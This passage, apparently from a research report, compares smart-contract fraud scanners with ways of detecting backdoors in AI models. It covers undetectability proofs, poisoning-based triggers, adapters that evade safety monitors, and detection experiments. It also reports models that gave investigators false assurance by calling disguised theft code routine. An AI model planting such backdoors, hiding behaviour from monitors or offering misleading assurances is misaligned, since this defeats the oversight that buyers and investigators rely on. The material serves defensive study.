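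Average precision was 81.8% and recall 85.4%, but precision varied greatly by type. Nearly 95% of the warnings about functions that secretly raise a tax on transfers were right, compared with only 28% of those about tampering with balances. Some legitimate tokens change every holder's balance by design, and others pay rewards by adjusting balances directly, so the code for a legitimate feature can look the same as the code for theft.

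All 269 contracts were malicious, so in this test a false alarm meant naming the wrong kind of trap. To see how often TrapHunter flags contracts that aren't malicious, the researchers collected 48 new contracts from Ethereum and inspected them by hand. TrapHunter flagged all 25 malicious ones and 6 of the other 23.

The main result has another problem. With GPT-5, TrapHunter identified 436 of the 501 labelled traps, and the replay confirmed 373. The researchers report that they inspected the other 63 and found no real traps, yet they had counted all 63 as correct when calculating recall. Either some of the original labels were wrong, or the replay rejected real traps.

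| Tool and tester | Test set | Precision | Recall | Honest contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPWarner, by its developers | 69 contracts from rug pulls | 91.8% | 85.9% | Not measured |
| CRPWarner, by RPHunter's developers | 645 rug pulls and 1,675 benign tokens | 31.2% | 56.2% | 47.3% |
| Pied-Piper, by RPHunter's developers | Same | 58.8% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| GoPlus (a commercial scanner), by RPHunter's developers | Same | 74.0% | 78.2% | 10.6% |
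| RPHunter, by its developers | Same | 95.3% | 93.8% | 1.8% |
| TrapHunter, by its developers | 269 malicious contracts | 81.8% | 85.4% | Not measured |
| TrapHunter, by its developers | 48 new contracts | 80.6% | 100% | 26% (6 of 23) |

A tool that scores well on a test set can still perform poorly in use, because fraud may be much rarer among the contracts that people want to check. In RPHunter's test, more than a quarter of the tokens were rug pulls. Suppose instead that 10 out of 1,000 audited projects are rug pulls, a hypothetical figure because nobody knows the real one. At the rates in the table, RPHunter would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 18 honest projects, so only a third of its flags would be correct. CRPWarner would catch five or six and wrongly flag nearly 470 honest projects. The same arithmetic applies to screening AI models for backdoors.

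### What the scanners miss

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Rug Pull Causes, Datasets, and Detection Tools in DeFi*, read 58 academic and industry sources published up to September 2023 and sorted the causes of rug pulls into 34 types. They then compared this list with the documented features of 14 detection tools. Together the tools covered 25 types, and De.Fi covered the most of any single tool, at 21.

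None covered the other nine. Some of these, such as trading with oneself to fake demand, leave no trace in the contract. Others are in the code, including hidden fees, functions that freeze an account and functions that destroy other people's tokens. Another of the nine is a false claim to have locked the trading pool, similar to the one for which a jury convicted SafeMoon's chief executive.

Sun and colleagues also ran the scanners on 30 real cases, and the results were worse than the feature lists suggested. In the 15 cases that combined several tricks, the best scanner identified half of the tricks on average, and three scanners identified none. Dexanalyzer achieved a perfect score on the 15 simpler cases, but the results table lists a hit or a miss for only four of them. Restrictions on selling make up 1,985 of the 2,360 examples in the researchers' collection. All eight scanners that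 returned a result for the one simple case of this type missed it. The 30 cases included no honest contracts, so the test does not measure how often the scanners raise false alarms.

The research tools also have blind spots, some of which match the gaps in the audit record. CRPWarner's developers acknowledge that it has trouble finding the logic contract behind a proxy, which is where Swaprum's owner put the malicious code. TrapHunter's developers excluded from their test any contract whose harmful part was in a separate contract, because the source code was often unavailable. That rule would have excluded StableMagnet, whose harmful code was in a library.

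### Language models and contracts written to deceive

Language models might in principle do better than fixed rules, because they can consider what a function is for. *ContractLens* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models on contracts from BNB Chain. One of these models, used without adaptation, sorted malicious contracts from benign ones with 51% accuracy, about as well as a coin toss. A simple classifier trained on selected parts of the same model's internal activity reached 92%.

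However, they labelled a contract malicious if it had any of ten features, including minting, blacklists and transfer fees. Two thirds of the 32,141 contracts met that definition. USDC would presumably have met it too, since its issuer openly keeps the power to mint. The classifier learned to recognize these powers, which is useful, but it had no examples to teach it to tell an honest owner from a thief.

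None of these test sets consists of contracts designed to fool a particular reader. Entrants in the Underhanded Solidity Contest wrote such contracts, but the contest did not measure how often the tricks would succeed, because the judges knew that every entry contained one. To measure this, the organizers would have had to mix the entries with honestly written contracts and give them to reviewers who did not know which were which.

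In *The Deception Delta*, Schefold (2026) ran an experiment closer to this on language models. He works for the state criminal police in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, where investigators may encounter suspicious contracts with no published source code. He prepared 13 contracts. Nine contained a disguised way for a privileged account to take users' deposits, two contained an undisguised one, and two were harmless. He gave the bytecode to 22 models, with six sets of instructions, and collected 8,528 usable answers.

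Even when contracts were undisguised, the models detected the theft mechanism in only 41% of their answers. Disguise halved that rate to 21%, and on the hardest contracts it fell to between 2% and 4%. Five models, from two companies, detected more than half of the disguised mechanisms, while most of the others detected fewer than 15%.

Some of the wrong answers resemble the mistakes of human auditors. For one contract, models correctly described how the owner could take the money, then accepted the contract's own description and called the mechanism routine bookkeeping. Schefold calls this rationalization. Such an answer would be worse for an investigator than no answer, because it combines an accurate description of the code with a false assurance that it is safe. Changing the models' instructions made little difference on the best-disguised contracts. Warning the models to ignore any instructions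 embedded in the code did not help on average, and made some models worse.

The test was deliberately difficult. Schefold wrote the contracts with help from Claude Opus, tried each one on the same model, and revised the next to remove whatever had exposed the previous one. A careful thief could do this too, but most of the thieves in the public record put in much less effort. The models also had no tools, no transaction history and only one chance to answer.

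Access to source code may matter most. Schefold contrasts his results with those of Thornton, who added misleading comments to vulnerable source code in 9,366 trials and found that detection rates barely changed. A model that has the source can check a comment against the code beside it. Auditors normally have the source too, so Schefold's low detection rates apply more to examining unverified contracts, such as the library that StableMagnet's developers deployed, than to typical audits.

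## What inspection can establish about code and about weights

The bytecode in Schefold's test was hard to read, but every instruction in it had a fixed meaning. With enough time, an analyst can work out which functions a contract has, which accounts may call them and how each call changes the stored balances. An auditor's list of the owner's powers may be incomplete, as CertiK's seems to have been at Merlin. But a complete list exists, and another reader can check the auditor's list against the code.

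Nobody can yet draw up a list of functions and permissions from a language model's weights. The file contains only numbers, and the model uses many of the same numbers for every task. Training a backdoor into the model changes numbers that also produce the behaviour the buyer wants. An auditor can read any weight exactly and still not know what it does. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) makes the same point about suppliers who offer to disclose everything, since people cannot interpret a table of weights the way they interpret source code.

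### Four analogies and their limits

The parts of a contract that mattered in the thefts have rough counterparts in a supplied model. One counterpart is an adapter, a small set of weight changes that a supplier ships separately for use with a larger base model. Each analogy below fails at some point.

| In a contract | Nearest counterpart in a model | What they have in common | Where the analogy fails |
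|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed code | Weights | Anyone with two copies can check whether they are identical | Each instruction has a defined meaning, but a single weight has none on its own |
| Source code | Training recipe: data, code, settings and random numbers | Each produces the thing that people run | Recompiling is cheap and gives the same bytecode; retraining is expensive, and new random numbers give new weights |
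| Linked library | Adapter, or the software that loads the model | Harm can enter through a part that nobody examined, as at StableMagnet | Auditors can read loading software as they read a library, but an adapter is more weights |
| Upgrade power | Later model updates | An audit describes only the version examined, as at Swaprum | The blockchain records every upgrade, but a supplier who runs the model on its own computers can change it unseen |

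The biggest difference is between source code and a training recipe. A careful reader can work out what a contract will do from its source. A recipe describes how the weights were made, and even the people who wrote it have to run the finished model to learn much about its behaviour. However, a buyer who downloads weights can keep the audited version, whereas Swaprum's users had to accept whatever the owner installed.

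### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, even for an examiner who has all the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain simple models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it has set aside. But a company that planted a backdoor could use a secret key to slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and get it approved. It could then sell this service to applicants.

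"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *h′* a backdoored one. Let *A* be any examination that finishes in a practical amount of time (formally, polynomial time) and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such *A*, the difference

|Pr[*A*(*h′*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the planter chooses larger security settings. An examination that flagged 90% of the backdoored classifiers would therefore flag almost exactly 90% of the honest ones as well.

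If the examiner can only run the model and see its answers, the theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Even an examiner who could also run the original, clean classifier would be unable to find an input on which the two give different answers. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this kind of backdoor from someone reading the weights, so an audit of the weights might reveal something odd.

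The result covers two kinds of network when the examiner has the architecture, weights and training data. Both have a single hidden layer (a stage of calculation between input and output) with random weights. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the other, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a particular sort of faint pattern in noisy data. A fast solution to either problem would remove the guarantee for that kind of network.

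Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is too broad for an examiner who has the weights. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) says the theorem covers "certain classification models", which fits the proof better. Language models have many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners usually train a network's random starting weights further, and they call their result for examiners with full access a proof of concept.

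Later theory has extended the idea to deeper networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, the honest and backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner tell them apart. But according to Vafa, the network needs a random first layer that compresses its input and must meet some other conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses the same question for language models and for networks deliberately made unintelligible.

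### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes what a supplier could do and is not evidence that any supplier has done it. Most published backdoors in language models come from a cruder method, training on poisoned examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with the unwanted response. Goldwasser and colleagues thought these backdoors would probably be detectable, because existing defences look for the statistical traces they leave.

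*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on what poisoning can hide. Suppose a planter wants a model to misbehave on all inputs that satisfy a secret rule, and trains it on many inputs labelled according to that rule. If this works, the model has learned to recognize the rule from examples. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can then learn the rule by repeating the planter's training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the planter fails too.

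Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key, one easy and one based on a hard cryptographic problem. With the easy rule, the planter's and the defender's success rose together. With the hard rule, both stayed at chance.

This result is consistent with the 2022 theorem, whose backdoors do not depend on poisoned labels. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not supply these examples, which in practice come from adversarial testing or analysis after an incident. An auditor examining a new model may have none and would first have to discover that a backdoor existed. The result is more useful after an attack, when a defender who has seen some triggers wants to block the rest.

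A trusted reference model can also help the examiner, but how much depends on what the supplier claims to have done. These points are inferences from the theorem and from contract practice. If the supplier claims to have delivered a public base model unchanged, comparing hashes shows whether that is true, as it does for bytecode. If the supplier fine-tuned the base model, the weights should differ, and the comparison only narrows the search to the changes. An auditor could have read the altered lines of code at Merlin, but here the changes are a table of numbers. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, even a model of the same design without malicious logic would have different weights from the reference, so a difference would prove nothing.

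Comparing two models' answers is a weaker check than comparing their weights, because the theorem allows for backdoors that nobody without the key can find by querying the model, even with the clean original to compare against. Both checks also assume that the reference model is clean.

Buyers could instead ask for proof of how the supplier trained the model, which would be the nearest thing to source verification. Cryptographic methods let a supplier prove that it carried out an agreed calculation correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a proof of training would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the algorithm. The buyer could provide those numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

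Producing such a proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training alone. The proof also suits only a buyer who chooses the data and the algorithm and pays someone else for computing power. Most organizations that take a finished language model want the supplier's expertise too. A proof that the supplier followed its own training recipe would not show them that the recipe was harmless, just as source verification does not show that a contract's source code is harmless.

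### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A different defence is for the buyer to treat every supplied model as though it might have a backdoor and remove whatever is there. The computer scientist Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem, compared this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

The 2022 paper already contained a partial version, in which the buyer adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a tiny change to the input makes little difference. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor to need a larger change.

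*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger method for problems with a known mathematical structure. Vafa, a co-author, explains the idea with a calculator that occasionally gives wrong answers. To add 595 and 1,431 safely, the user picks a random number *r*, uses the calculator to work out (595 + *r*) + (1,431 − *r*), repeats this with other random numbers, and takes the most common result. Tampering with the original sum doesn't matter, because the user never asks for it directly.

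The same approach works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of *n* measurements. To get a safe answer for a particular input, the buyer draws a random line through it and picks two other points on the line, each of which on its own looks like an ordinary random input. An accurate model will usually be right about both. The buyer extrapolates linearly from those two answers to the original input, repeats the process with new random lines and takes the median. A supplier who corrupted the model's answers near that input gains little, because the buyer mostly queries the model on inputs far from it.

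The method loses accuracy because small errors at the two distant points grow roughly in proportion to *n* by the time the line reaches the input. To give a final answer within some margin, the basic method needs a model whose error is usually at most 1/(20*n*) of that margin. With 1,000 measurements, the model would have to be 20,000 times as precise as the answer the buyer needs. However, the buyer needs no new labelled data, while training a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples that grows with *n*.

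Goldwasser and colleagues give similar methods for polynomials, where the errors grow much faster, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the method produces an entire clean model. All of the methods query the model without looking at its weights. They guarantee that the buyer gets essentially the same result whether or not the original model had a backdoor, provided that it was accurate on average. The buyer can check that accuracy with a modest number of examples.

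The main assumption is that the task's correct answers follow, at least approximately, one of these simple patterns. Nobody has shown that good replies to a language model's users do. The paper presents its evidence as preliminary and leaves open whether the method would work on wider classes of real data, or whether access to the weights would help. The method must also require fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the buyer could train one instead.

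Contract auditors sometimes give comparable advice, as when CertiK advised SafeMoon about its owner's control of the LP tokens. This is only an analogy, but in both cases the remedy works without proof of malicious intent. It is easier to apply to a contract because the auditor can identify which power to remove.

Another defence tries to recognize triggers as they arrive, without changing the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which an attacker alters a function at one randomly chosen input and a defender must notice when that input appears. They show that an efficient defence exists whenever the original function comes from an efficiently learnable class. But under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to describe almost any practical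 computation. A guarantee for language models would therefore have to depend on some more specific property of those models.

### Proving one named property of code

For ordinary software, examiners can sometimes replace judgement with proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

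The work started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a stated size, including those a fuzz test never tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

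The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for anyone to read, but a proof checker can verify them. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are therefore well suited to writing proofs, because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce. The same reasoning applies to proofs from a dishonest supplier, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

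The buyer still has to examine the statement that the supplier proved. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* warns that formal verification cannot guarantee that a formal statement means what people intended. People must check this themselves, and for a full cryptographic protocol they may have to read a thousand lines. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by proving something true but irrelevant.

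For example, Merlin's pool contract could have passed a proof that it never crashed, because the unlimited allowance and the theft both worked as the code was written. To rule out the theft, someone would have had to state a different property, such as that nobody can take tokens from a pool except by trading for them, collecting a stated fee or withdrawing a deposit. An attempt to prove this would have failed and led the auditors towards the two lines. SolidProof's checks had the same limitation, since they covered only named promises.

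Researchers have also proved properties of the tools that contract developers use. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind a popular proof checker, describes how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs that handle references to data unsafely. With Claude's help, Sergey wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days, which would have taken an estimated five or six months without AI. The result makes the language more trustworthy, but it does not show whether a particular contract lets its owner take the deposits.

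### ServeGuard and the limits of proof for weights

Dahlem and Vieira designed ServeGuard to prove one property of an adapter, which concerns safety monitors. These monitors watch selected features of a model's internal state while the model runs, but an adapter can respond to information in parts of that state that the monitors don't cover.

An auditor cannot identify a dishonest adapter by looking for heavy use of those hidden parts, because they make up most of the internal state and almost any adapter will use them. On GPT-2, an early language model, an honestly trained adapter had 88% of its strength there, by one measure, and a random one had 91%.

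ServeGuard therefore requires the publisher to build an adapter that cannot use changes to the internal state that the monitor cannot detect. If the internal state is a vector *x* and the monitor is a matrix *M*, the monitor receives only *Mx*. A common type of adapter multiplies *x* by a matrix *A* and then by a matrix *B*. ServeGuard requires that *A* = *CM* for some matrix *C*, so the adapter's contribution is *BAx* = *BCMx*. *M* turns any change that the monitor cannot detect into zero, so the change cannot affect the adapter's contribution.

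The publisher supplies a zero-knowledge proof of this, which the buyer can check without learning *A*. In its basic form, the proof for one layer of GPT-2 took 6.4 seconds to produce and about a tenth of a second to check. On a model with half a billion weights, restricted adapters kept 98 to 99% of the improvement that unrestricted ones achieved, even when the monitor had access to only a quarter of the internal state.

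A buyer has to read the certificate narrowly, because it requires a public base model and covers only one of the ways an adapter can change a model's calculations. It also depends on the choice of monitor, and Dahlem and Vieira warn that a buyer who picks one at random gets a certificate that "certifies almost nothing". They also built an adapter that passed every check even though it changed the model's output seven times as much on a chosen trigger as on other text. The certificate was still correct, because the adapter used only information available to the monitor.

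Proving that nothing harmful is present requires a definition of harm. For a contract, this is difficult but not hopeless, because most of the harm is assets going to the wrong people, and the code determines where assets can go. For a language model, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer that covers everything a user might ask.

Even a well-defined property of a model's behaviour may be impossible to check. A classifier is robust if small changes to an input never change its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one, even though a small change to any input would change its answer. An efficient test that accepts the robust classifier would therefore almost always accept the backdoored one. ServeGuard avoids this problem because it checks a property of the weights' form rather than of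 the model's answers, and the publisher builds the adapter to have that property.

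## Experiments in finding planted behaviour in model weights

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, tested detectors blind. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started the programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as finding them. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the organizers of each round usually gave the competing teams a set of models labelled clean or poisoned, with 120 to 288 models in each of the seven rounds the paper lists. Each team used these to build a detector and submitted it to a server, which ran it on models the team had never seen and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Most contract scanners, by contrast, got their best scores in tests run by their own developers.

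The rounds covered image recognition, text tasks such as judging the sentiment of a passage, and agents that act in simulated environments. Large language models came late because, as Reese and colleagues write in the programme's final report (January 2026), work on them could begin only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Huster and colleagues tested whether poisoned models have larger weights, as they might if they must react strongly to a small trigger. On a round of image classifiers, the average size of the weights predicted poisoning no better than chance. A detector trained on the size of each block of weights separately reached 64% accuracy, so the weights evidently carried some trace of the poisoning, but nobody had a good explanation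 for the form it took.

Their own detector subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's, keeps the 1,000 weights that best distinguish poisoned models from clean ones in the labelled set, and combines them in a weighted sum. They report that this worked on most of the problems they tried. However, it needs dozens of labelled models of the same design, which a buyer with only one model does not have. It also works better when the models were trained from the same starting weights. When they had started from different random weights, the basic detector could do little better than guessing until the researchers sorted the weights in each block by size.

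In trigger inversion, the examiner works backwards from the model's behaviour, searching for a small change to the input that makes the model switch to another answer. The examiner treats a change that works unusually well as a possible trigger. This takes far more computing power. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

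Weight analysis worked best on small models when a reference set was available. It did much worse on large models, where the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector for poisoned adapters with the same problem. The detector separated good adapters from bad ones perfectly on models with 1.5 billion weights, but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the weights-only experiments described below used a language model with even 7 billion weights.

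The final report also examines overfitting, which happens when a detector learns the peculiarities of the models used to build it instead of the general signs of a backdoor. A hidden test set reveals only some of this overfitting if the organizers made the hidden models in the same way as the practice ones. Reese and colleagues found that detectors for one kind of AI often failed on another, and teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

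Some clean models also caused trouble because they had what the programme calls natural trojans. These are weaknesses that arise when a model learns a wrong shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that finds one has found a real flaw, but the flaw doesn't show whether the supplier was honest.

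The programme also could not guarantee that a repaired model was clean. Its methods reduced the threat, but some of the vulnerability could remain, and removing a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance is still an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary safety training does not dependably remove backdoors, but that a more specialized form of training has improved removal when the trigger is unknown.

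The final report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Khilar cites a separate competition in which the best searches recovered about 16% of the triggers' content from a language model, roughly what random sentences achieved.

### Checking an update against its brief

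Many organizations already have a base model they trust and want a supplier to improve it for one purpose, so they may not need to solve the problem in its general form. Bulut (2026) studied this narrower task in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* The buyer has the base model, the supplier's fine-tuned version (the update), and a brief of a few sentences stating what the update should change. The task is to determine whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

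Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model with 270 million weights, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. In the main backdoored versions, a trigger phrase in the prompt made the model send requests to the wrong host, the computer that should receive them. It replaced the ending ".test" in the host's name with ".invalid". (Nobody can register names with these endings, so the experiment was harmless.)

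A fixed script then subtracted the base model's weights from the update's and worked out which tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) the difference affected most. It listed the results on a single page, and most of them were noise. But on the page for one backdoored update, a row showed that the update raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, read the page together with the brief and six example tasks. It estimated the probability that the update did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover, and anything above 50% counted as a flag. None of these steps involved running text through the update.

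This reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). Bulut set the instructions, threshold and success criteria before making the test models, which makes these figures more trustworthy than most.

Two controls suggest that the reviewer was using the right evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirection, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. When he deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the brief allowed the redirection, it flagged only one. Contract scanners could not tell allowed redirection from disallowed redirection. The reviewer's ability to do so depends on a truthful brief, which the experiment assumed.

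The results were weaker for most other kinds of change. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 redirections to a destination the page was not designed for, 11 of 16 redirections to a look-alike address, and 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request. It caught none of the 12 changes that altered a single character of the host's name. Bulut also asked another language model to invent harmful changes, and the reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 updates containing them. The success rate of 40 of 47 therefore applies to the backdoor the method was built to find, and a buyer would not know in advance which kind of change to expect.

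The reviewer may also contribute less than its results suggest. A short script with a fixed rule, given the same pages, also flagged 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 clean updates, compared with the reviewer's 7. In a small first check on a model with a billion weights, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones.

The method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. The more informative half of the page was empty because it covers a part of the model that these adapters did not change. Other detectors have succeeded on small models after training on hundreds of labelled adapters, so this result doesn't show that backdoors in adapters are undetectable.

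### Running the model found more

Bulut compared the weight-reading method with one that runs the model and takes little compute. Bulut ran the base model and the update on each of the six example tasks, with the correct answers included in the input, for twelve runs in total. At every point in an answer, a script recorded the tokens to which the update assigned at least twice the probability that the base model did. The same reviewer then read a page of these differences.

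With this page it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean updates and 1 of 48 clean adapters. This page's lead over the weight page could be chance on full fine-tunes, but not on adapters, where the weight page caught none of the backdoored ones.

This worked even though none of the twelve runs included the trigger phrase, because the update also made "invalid" more likely at the end of a host's name when the phrase was absent. A tester who read only the finished code would probably have missed this, because the model would still have written "test". The undetectability theorem allows for backdoors that have no such effect without the trigger, but Bulut planted these with ordinary poisoned examples.

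These results favour the output comparison for a buyer who can run the update safely. They do not support the idea that reading weights is inherently more thorough.

### What a flag is worth

As with contract scanners, the value of a flag depends on how common the problem is. The table below applies Bulut's rates for the weight page to 10,000 updates.

| Share of updates with a backdoor | Backdoored updates flagged | Clean updates flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
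|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 9 of 10 | About 219 of 9,990 | About 4% |
| 1 in 100 | About 85 of 100 | About 217 of 9,900 | About 28% |
| 1 in 10 | About 851 of 1,000 | About 197 of 9,000 | About 81% |

If one update in 1,000 is backdoored, a buyer who rejects every flagged update will reject about 25 honest ones for each backdoored one. These figures also assume the measured rates are exact. Bulut calculates that the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 4.1%, which would reduce the share of flags that are correct to about 2% in the first row and 17% in the second.

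The output comparison does better by the same calculation. About 14% of its flags would be correct if one update in 1,000 were backdoored, and about 61% if one in 100 were. These estimates could easily be too high, because they rest on a single false alarm among 160 clean updates.

If one update in 100 has a backdoor, passing the weight review would lower the chance that an update has one from 1% to about 0.15%. This holds only for the type of backdoor Bulut's method was designed for. The method never caught the one-character change, so passing would be no evidence that an update is free of it.

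When the reviewer flags an update, it describes the suspected behaviour and lists the rows that support the suspicion, so a buyer can investigate the claim instead of simply rejecting the update. Repeating the same review would not remove many false alarms. Of the seven clean updates that the reviewer wrongly flagged, it flagged five again under a different brief, so the cause was apparently in their pages rather than a lapse by the reviewer. A different kind of check might remove more false alarms if it makes different mistakes.

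### Reading the trigger instead of the effect

Khilar's method can show what sets off a backdoor but not what the backdoor does, which is the reverse of Bulut's page. The test models answered simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, and the backdoor made them agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from the weights as the most suspicious of 49,152 tokens.

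The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's early response to each token. This measurement is nearly useless on its own because any two fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change the responses to the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes and looks for tokens with an unusually large change. In three cases tested with and without this comparison, the method found the trigger in all three with it and in none without it. The auditor runs the trusted base model once to prepare the measurements, but never runs the suspect model.

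The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, each with at most half a billion weights. Khilar fixed the procedure before choosing the triggers for this test. This is impressive for a method that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or of whether one exists, but all the models learned the same artificial task, and one eighth of their training examples contained the trigger.

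Khilar also tested whether the measurement could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. At first it flagged 2 of 6 clean models, because their makers had used a different training speed from the comparison models. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none. Six models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a method that flagged a third of all clean models would still flag none of six about 9% of the time.

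The method also recovered the trigger from one model after its backdoor had stopped working. In another model, resetting all the weights that the method reads left the backdoor almost fully effective. The method finds a sign that training singled out a phrase, which is good reason to test that phrase but doesn't prove that the backdoor works.

### Checking image classifiers without a reference model

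A buyer who has no trusted version of the model can't use any of these comparisons with a base model. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one, but only for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The auditor needs a small set of clean images. For each class, the auditor trains a small adapter to push the model towards that class and measures the change required. If a backdoor already steers images to one class, pushing the model there should take only a small change that mostly follows the existing weights.

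When a fifth of the training data was poisoned, the method's first guess at a backdoored model's target class was right 86.7% of the time. In a test on one image dataset with only 1% of the data poisoned, it found the right class 42% of the time, even though it could name several candidates.

The 86.7% also applies only to models that have a backdoor. For models that may be clean, the method takes its measurement twice, once with real images and once with artificial ones, and reports a confident finding only when both point to the same class. The two measurements agreed on about 70% of backdoored models, but also on 12 of 48 clean ones. At those rates, if one model in 100 were backdoored, only about 3% of confident findings would be correct.

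Here a false alarm may be tolerable, because a flagged model is repaired rather than rejected. Repair lowered the accuracy of the 12 clean models by 2.7 percentage points on average and by at most 4.7. In backdoored models whose target the method had identified, the trigger still worked about 20% of the time on average after repair. It worked much less often than this in most cases and much more often in a few, which fits TrojAI's conclusion about removal.

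### Making a model leak its trigger

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger or its effect in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that models with backdoors tend to memorize the poisoned examples that created them. The scanner uses prompts that make the model repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and tests each one for signs that it is a trigger (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

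One sign of a backdoor trigger is that the model's attention is concentrated on it, with little on the rest of the prompt. Another is that the output becomes much more predictable, because the trigger forces a particular response. The search is also easier because it rarely has to find the exact trigger. In some models, a single token from the original phrase was enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so this evidence extends to much larger models than Bulut's or Khilar's. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

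The scanner works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways. When run on six such models, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of them. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor too, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

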